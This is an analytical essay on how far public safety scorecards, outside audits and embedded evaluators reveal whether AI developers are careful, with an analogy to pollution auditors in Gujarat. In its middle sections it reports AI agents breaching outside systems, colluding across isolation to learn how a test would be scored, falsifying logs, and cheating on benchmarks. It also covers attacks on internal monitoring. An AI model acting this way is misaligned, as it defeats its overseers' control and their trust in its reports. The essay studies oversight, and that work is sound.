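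The clearest test would be what a developer does when competitive pressure eases. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and used it to make its models safer, its explanation for dropping the pause commitment would become much more believable, but competition would no longer be an adequate excuse if it kept going at full speed.

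## Scorecards built from public documents

Few customers or officials have time to read every developer's framework, system cards and incident reports, so several groups read them and publish scores. Each group chooses a list of questions, grades each company on them using the documents it collects, and combines the grades. Anyone who relies on a score needs to know whether it reflects what companies do or only what they publish, how easily a careless company could raise its score, and whether companies with high scores later have fewer incidents.

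### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators cover testing, such as whether a company runs controlled experiments on how much its model helps people cause harm. Others cover policies, such as whistleblower protection, and some cover a model's results on safety benchmarks that outside researchers designed.

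The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on the company's legal structure. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C and 0 for an F), averaged them in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

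The table also includes scores from two 2025 reports by the Future of Life Institute: the *AI Safety Index*, published in July, and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
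| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. DeepSeek and xAI have fallen the most since the winter, each losing more than half a point. xAI went from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, the only company whose score rose, moved from sixth to fourth. Anthropic's score hardly changed, although in that time the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for its own framework rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers liked the framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews, and evidently gave these more weight than the dropped promise.

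The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just publishes little about it. For example, it did not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a score directly, because taking part is one of the indicators and the survey lets companies supply evidence they have not published. Sixteen of its questions concern whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four governance indicators. xAI had answered the previous surveys but not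 this one, and its scores fell most in governance and information sharing, so some of its decline may be due to not answering.

The institute also has strong views about the companies it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. One panel member, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. Another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin later questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety.

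Such a panel may grade every company strictly, particularly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. That would lower the scores without necessarily changing the ranking. An indicator that credits companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks is more likely to change it. Acknowledging a risk doesn't commit a company to anything, and a company whose leaders sincerely think the danger is small would lose marks for saying so.

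Mistral, the French developer in last place, told Axios that the index's method penalises open-source work like its own, because customers who download its models decide how to adapt them and can add the controls they need. In The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, Max Tegmark said the institute he leads had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

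Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very difficult once they have their own copy. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral had not. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and their scores were more than twice as high as Mistral's.

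### Marking the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked only at the companies' safety frameworks. They scored the 12 companies that had published one, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise but had not kept it.

Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. They gave lower marks to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclose that their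 organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The four parts of the assessment count equally:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
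| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A composite score of 54% is three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks. Companies could improve considerably by copying one another, especially in governance. Most had no senior executive responsible for risk, for instance, while Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion. Even the composite is well below full marks because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets.

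The scores measure what companies have written down. As the assessors point out, a company with strong internal practices and a brief framework could score below a careless one with a detailed framework. They also gave credit for having a commitment without judging whether it was any good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. A high score doesn't mean that the promises will last, either. The Anthropic policy they assessed contained the pledge to pause, which the company later dropped.

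*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. Sixteen companies agreed in 2023 and 2024 to eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and research into social risks. The paper turns these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that each company did what it promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

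Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, and they acknowledge that companies therefore control their own scores. The method can't distinguish a broken promise from one that a company kept without publishing evidence. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had poor security, but others may have withheld details that could help thieves. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made no such products got full marks.

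The wording of the commitments made scoring harder. It is difficult to say, for example, whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy". Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, compared with about half if they had handed out the same share of points at random. They then settled the remaining cases by discussion. Even if a company had clearly kept a promise, that would not show that the promise had changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it.

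### Marking transparency

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured only disclosure. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including the sources of training data, the water used in training and whistleblower protections. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

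The drop in the average score exaggerates the decline in disclosure because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the revision deliberately set a higher standard for useful disclosure. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the energy and computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

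A company's score depends heavily on how much effort it puts into the exercise. In 2024, the researchers first asked companies to submit their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The disclosures helped outsiders, but a company can publish a fact about its training data without changing how it trains or releases a model. IBM, which ranked first in 2025, had scored zero for protecting model weights in the White House study.

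### Counting safety staff

The size of a developer's safety staff seems harder to fake than a policy, because salaries cost money every year. The data company Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff across four developers, and the companies objected to the count. Any outside count depends on what qualifies as safety work. An engineer who builds filters for a product may reduce more risk than a researcher with "safety" in their job title, and a company could raise its total by renaming jobs.

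Headcount is also a poor measure of a safety team's authority. Wang and colleagues gave credit for "empowering" trust and safety teams only if a company identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the power to act. Google and the start-up Inflection met this standard, but OpenAI, the study's top scorer, did not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. A small team that can delay a launch may be more useful than a large one that cannot. The absence of a team is easier to interpret, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI.

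### How far the scorecards agree

The scorecards broadly agree about the leading companies, as the table shows for developers that appear in at least two of them.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Safety framework | White House commitments | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | Middle group |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | Middle group |
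| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign | 14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None published | Did not sign | Bottom group |
| IBM | Not graded | Not graded | 53% | 95 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the graders read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of the evidence behind them from SaferAI. If a company's documents were misleading, several scorecards could contain the same mistake.

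The rankings differ mostly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described specific threats, while Google's relied more on wording that left the company free to choose. The institute put Google well ahead after also considering its research, testing and model reports. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge what a company was good at.

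Tests of the models themselves give more varied results, including differences between one company's models that a single grade would hide. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks run by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One measured how often models cheated to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, which succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

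Gray Swan also found that open models were generally easier to manipulate, so Mistral's complaint about documents does not address all of the concern about open models. However, developers can game these tests like other benchmarks, and the results show how a model behaves in a set of scenarios, not whether its developer would delay a release.

### What a careless company could do to its score

A company could improve its grade considerably with paperwork, without testing a model or strengthening a safeguard. Suppose Mistral published a framework and a whistleblowing policy, answered the survey and disclosed more about its models, and reviewers raised its grades for frameworks, governance and information sharing to a C. Its overall score would rise from 0.33 to about 1.2, moving it from ninth place to fifth. Reviewers might suspect that the documents were empty, but they would have no inside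 information to confirm it.

Because documents are easy to produce, not publishing one can be stronger evidence about a developer than publishing one. Suppose 95% of careful developers publish a framework and 60% of careless ones do. Publishing one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (95% ÷ 60%), which raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 61%. Not publishing one has a ratio of 0.125 (5% ÷ 40%), which lowers the probability from 50% to 11%. These illustrative percentages would be different in a country where companies normally deal with regulators privately, which is why the institute gives its reviewers background on Chinese law.

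### Whether a good grade predicts fewer incidents

The groups that produce these scorecards do not appear to have tested whether their scores predict incidents. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the best practices could make AI substantially safer, but only if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which they assume.

The grades can be roughly compared with the intrusions of 2026. The four developers whose agents are known to have entered outside organisations' systems, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, also had the four highest grades in July. If grades and intrusions were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 126. Taken literally, the result would mean that developers with higher grades are more likely to have agents that enter outside systems.

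A better explanation is that these companies have some of the most capable models and that all four used the same testing contractor, Irregular, so their cases were not independent. The openness that earns marks on a scorecard also makes incidents more likely to become public. Counting known incidents therefore cannot validate the grades, though the comparison doesn't show that the grades are useless.

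A proper test would record the grades on one date and count each company's incidents over the next year or two, using a source that does not depend on voluntary disclosure. It would also adjust for how much work each company's agents had done and how capable those agents were. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care with others because federal law required factories to report their emissions. Outsiders have no comparable figures for AI, and California's yearly summaries of incident reports will leave out the companies' names.

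Even with good data, there are few companies to compare. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways. To reach the usual 5% significance level, the ranking by incident rate would have to match the ranking by grade exactly or differ by only one swap between neighbours, which would happen by chance in 5 of the 120 cases. A scorecard that was informative but got a few companies wrong would probably fail this test. Researchers could learn more by following individual indicators across several years and many smaller developers. For example, they could check whether companies whose safety teams can block a launch have fewer serious incidents than companies whose teams can only advise.

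## Auditors and evaluators with inside access

The groups that produce scorecards mostly read what companies choose to publish. An external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices, can also see evidence that the company did not select, if the company gives it access. A careless developer can write a reassuring report about as easily as a careful one, but it risks more by letting an outsider read the logs behind the report.

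Outside checks seem to be rare even in published safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University looked at ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external stress test of its main claim. Navaie presents this as a pilot with a single reader. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

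### Four kinds of outside check

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work that answer different questions.

| Check | Access it needs | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally with its safeguards switched off, and enough time | How the company's other models behave, or what it will do about a bad result |
| Reviewing a company's report | The unredacted report, the documents behind it and staff who can answer questions | Whether the company held back evidence that the reviewer did not know to ask for |
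| Auditing compliance with a framework | Dated records of tests and decisions, and interviews | Whether the framework asks for enough |
| Investigating an incident | Complete logs, the models involved, staff and training data | How often similar incidents go undetected |

Developers have usually controlled the terms of model testing. According to information the Future of Life Institute collected in late 2025, no outside tester had continuous access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for more than three weeks before its release. Google allowed up to five weeks and xAI more than five. Google paid its testers but did not name them. OpenAI had the final say over its system card's account of outside tests. Those tests finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, but it excuses a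 company that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Even a good test covers only the model the evaluator receives. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. Less than two weeks later, agents running Sol took part in the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach, but an unreleased prototype caused most of the damage.

An outside review of a company's risk report can correct what the company tells the public. The main example is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In one, METR concluded that the public version understated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But when METR reviewed the February 2026 report, it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of its evidence out of the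 public version.

A compliance audit is closer to checking a company's accounts. An auditor could have discovered Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 by comparing the test logs with the deadlines, without waiting for the company to admit them. Incident investigations need the most access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

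### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much the terms of access determine what outsiders learn. No regulator ordered the investigation. METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

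The agreement listed seven questions about which models were involved, what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs one of its teams had seen in May. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had investigated properly.

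The investigation could therefore establish much about the agents but little about how careful OpenAI had been. It also did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but it concerns a question METR had wanted investigators to ask.

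OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on its premises and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule meant to include every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

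They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them.

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise. Such a statement is valuable because readers who can't see what was removed can still notice if an evaluator declines to make it.

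The report supplied an independent account of what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The known falsifications were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Even when a company is honest, future auditors will have to consider whether the logs they receive are accurate.

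OpenAI's report drew partly on this work. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their work, so their involvement is not an endorsement of it. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

OpenAI's willingness to provide more data is some evidence in its favour, because it could have ended the work after two days. The evidence would be stronger if the breach had not already been public, since by late July refusing an investigation would have embarrassed any developer.

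### What became of the September promises

Outside testers and investigators usually leave after a few days or weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host longer-term embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* reports that both companies also said reviewers could publish without the company's editorial control, except for limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged information.

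Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, privileged legal information or the models' architecture.

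Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators have weaker rights under a system with three tiers:

- in the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish;
- in the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge;
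- in the third, which so far applies to METR, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, with four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
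| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and the systems that monitor for it | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

These terms fall short of what Sam Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, but he still welcomed the pilots and thought all four organisations were good choices.

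The limits on interviews may matter most. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. An employee who believed that managers had ignored a warning would therefore have to either keep quiet or raise it in front of those managers.

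Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes are largely in the published terms.

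Apollo obtained some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each restriction affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential. They let readers lower their confidence by an appropriate amount, even though the missing evidence stays hidden.

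The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that they would spend much of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both may be right, because six people can't certify that a company is safe, but they can find things it would have preferred to omit, and the company doesn't know in advance where they will look.

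### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An evaluator with excellent access might still soften its findings to please the company that invited it. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested changes to this arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

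The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the others under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

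Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their characters.

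Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a clean audit. Under the old system, 93% of factories passed on particulates, but only 41% met the limit. If every factory that met the limit passed, the other 52 points were false passes. Since 59% of factories broke the limit, a violator had an 88% chance of passing (52 ÷ 59). The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.88), which would raise a 50% belief that a factory complied to only 53%. The new rules didn't change what the auditors measured, but if they cut false passes on particulates by the same 80% as false passes overall, a violator's chance of passing would fall to about 18%. The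 ratio would then rise to 5.7 and the belief to 85%.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its auditors also measured a quantity that others could measure again. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, and even an honest one may be wrong, which the new payment rules would not fix.

### Money, jobs and the next invitation

AI developers still choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, but payment arrangements vary more. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free credits to use their models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of these credits. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR reported raising over six months in 2026, so losing the credits would not threaten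 its survival.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is also an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if it published something damaging. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

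A possible purchase can create a similar conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, which is a reason to treat that work as technical help more than as an audit.

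Staff movement is harder to deal with. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that developers have hired staff away from evaluators by offering higher pay and shares. A staff member who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it, even if their current employer takes no payment from developers. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period before taking such a job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes provisions on these periods and on disclosing conflicts of interest.

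The main pressure on evaluators that refuse payment is the need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues stood by their substantive claims, but wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They had a reasonable argument for caution, since a harsh report that led every developer to refuse access would leave the public knowing less. But Gujarat's auditors faced the same pressure whenever they hoped a factory would hire them again, and the experiment relieved it by no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would not be enough if developers could still decide whom to let in.

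METR has also negotiated better terms over time. It says its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, involved more access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier work. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood researcher attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Its decision to publish them is some evidence that it isn't only trying to please the companies that give it access.

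Developers have some good reasons to restrict access. One is that evaluators who can see everything are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators therefore need good security to be given wide access, but the risk of theft doesn't explain why they should need permission to speak to an employee.

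### Proposals, bills and the White House accord

Proposals for AI audits differ in who picks the auditor, who pays, who sets the standard and what happens after a failure. The table compares some of these proposals with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the standard | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The state | Possible penalties, but few reports of violations |
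| Gujarat's experiment | Random draw | A central pool | The state | Possible penalties |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders | METR, for its own assessments | Publicity |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| A self-regulatory organisation | Evaluators certified by the organisation | The organisation | The organisation, under a government department | Enforcement by the organisation |

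The last row is the Council on Foreign Relations' proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs and pays for but that gets its authority from the law, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Congress would give the AI version power to certify evaluators, set rules and enforce them. The council suggests that, in the meantime, developers finance an independent grantmaker, which would fund the evaluators. That resembles Gujarat's central pool and would weaken the link between a particular developer's money and a particular finding.

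The White House accord gives companies the most discretion. Developers agreed to external audits, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it or failed an audit might be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty.

Under California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. Developers might then choose the most lenient body, as Gujarat's factories could when hiring auditors. A second California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This could deter the worst auditors but would leave developers free to choose among the rest. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of large developers. The value of those audits as evidence will depend heavily on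 whether developers can replace an auditor whose findings they dislike.

AVERI, the research institute Miles Brundage founded, focuses on how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest resembles today's outside testing, with limited time and access. The highest would involve continuous checking, strong enough to withstand deliberate deception by the company and to support an international treaty. The levels would prevent a company from presenting a two-week test as a full investigation. The levels don't cover who hires the auditor, so an auditor with extensive access could still have a conflict of interest.

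Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of a company's claims. Suppose a system card contains 100 specific claims, five of which are false, and an auditor checks 20. If the auditor picks the 20 at random, the chance of catching at least one false claim is about 68%, whereas a company choosing the 20 could leave out all five. Because the company doesn't know which claims the auditor will check, it has reason to get all 100 right. But it could also make its claims too vague to be false, so someone else has to specify what a system card must cover.

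### Auditing a weak standard

Compliance audits have a similar problem because a developer can write itself a framework that is easy to follow, as critics say Anthropic did for California's law. Suppose 98% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would pass an audit against such a framework. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, even if the auditor is completely honest.

The audit would still show whether the company does what its framework says, so a customer could compare two companies' frameworks knowing that both are followed. Auditors can also comment on whether a company's safeguards are adequate, as METR does when it reviews Anthropic's reasoning about risk. And an incident investigation can find that agents escaped their limits whether or not a framework mentioned it. But a pass is good evidence of care only if someone other than the developer sets a minimum standard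 that careless companies often fail.

### Which designs would survive a race

Racing threatens any check that a developer can shorten, postpone or end, especially tests that must finish before a launch. Embedded evaluators should be less vulnerable because they can work while the company trains and releases models, without having to delay either. But the company can still restrict their access when they find something awkward at a bad time.

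Voluntary arrangements may also converge on the weakest terms. Anthropic bears a greater risk of leaks and damaging findings than OpenAI because it has given METR wider access. If customers and officials give both companies similar credit for having "embedded evaluators", Anthropic has little commercial reason to maintain that access. The wider access would last longer if buyers and journalists asked about interviews, redactions and publication rights instead of counting the organisations involved.

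A legal duty to admit auditors that applied to every developer would remove most of this pressure, because no company would fall behind its rivals by complying. Observers would then distinguish careful developers from careless ones by what the auditors found, rather than by whether a company had admitted them. The law would need to assign the auditors, fund them in advance and set the dates on which they publish. Developers outside its jurisdiction would still be exempt, and companies would complain that those rivals could move faster.

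Without such a law, a developer could make its own arrangement harder to abandon by signing a contract that guarantees access for several years, lets the evaluator choose its own staff and questions, and requires public notice of any change in terms. A careless company would be reluctant to sign, because it would give up the power to remove the evaluators just before a launch, when it might most want to.
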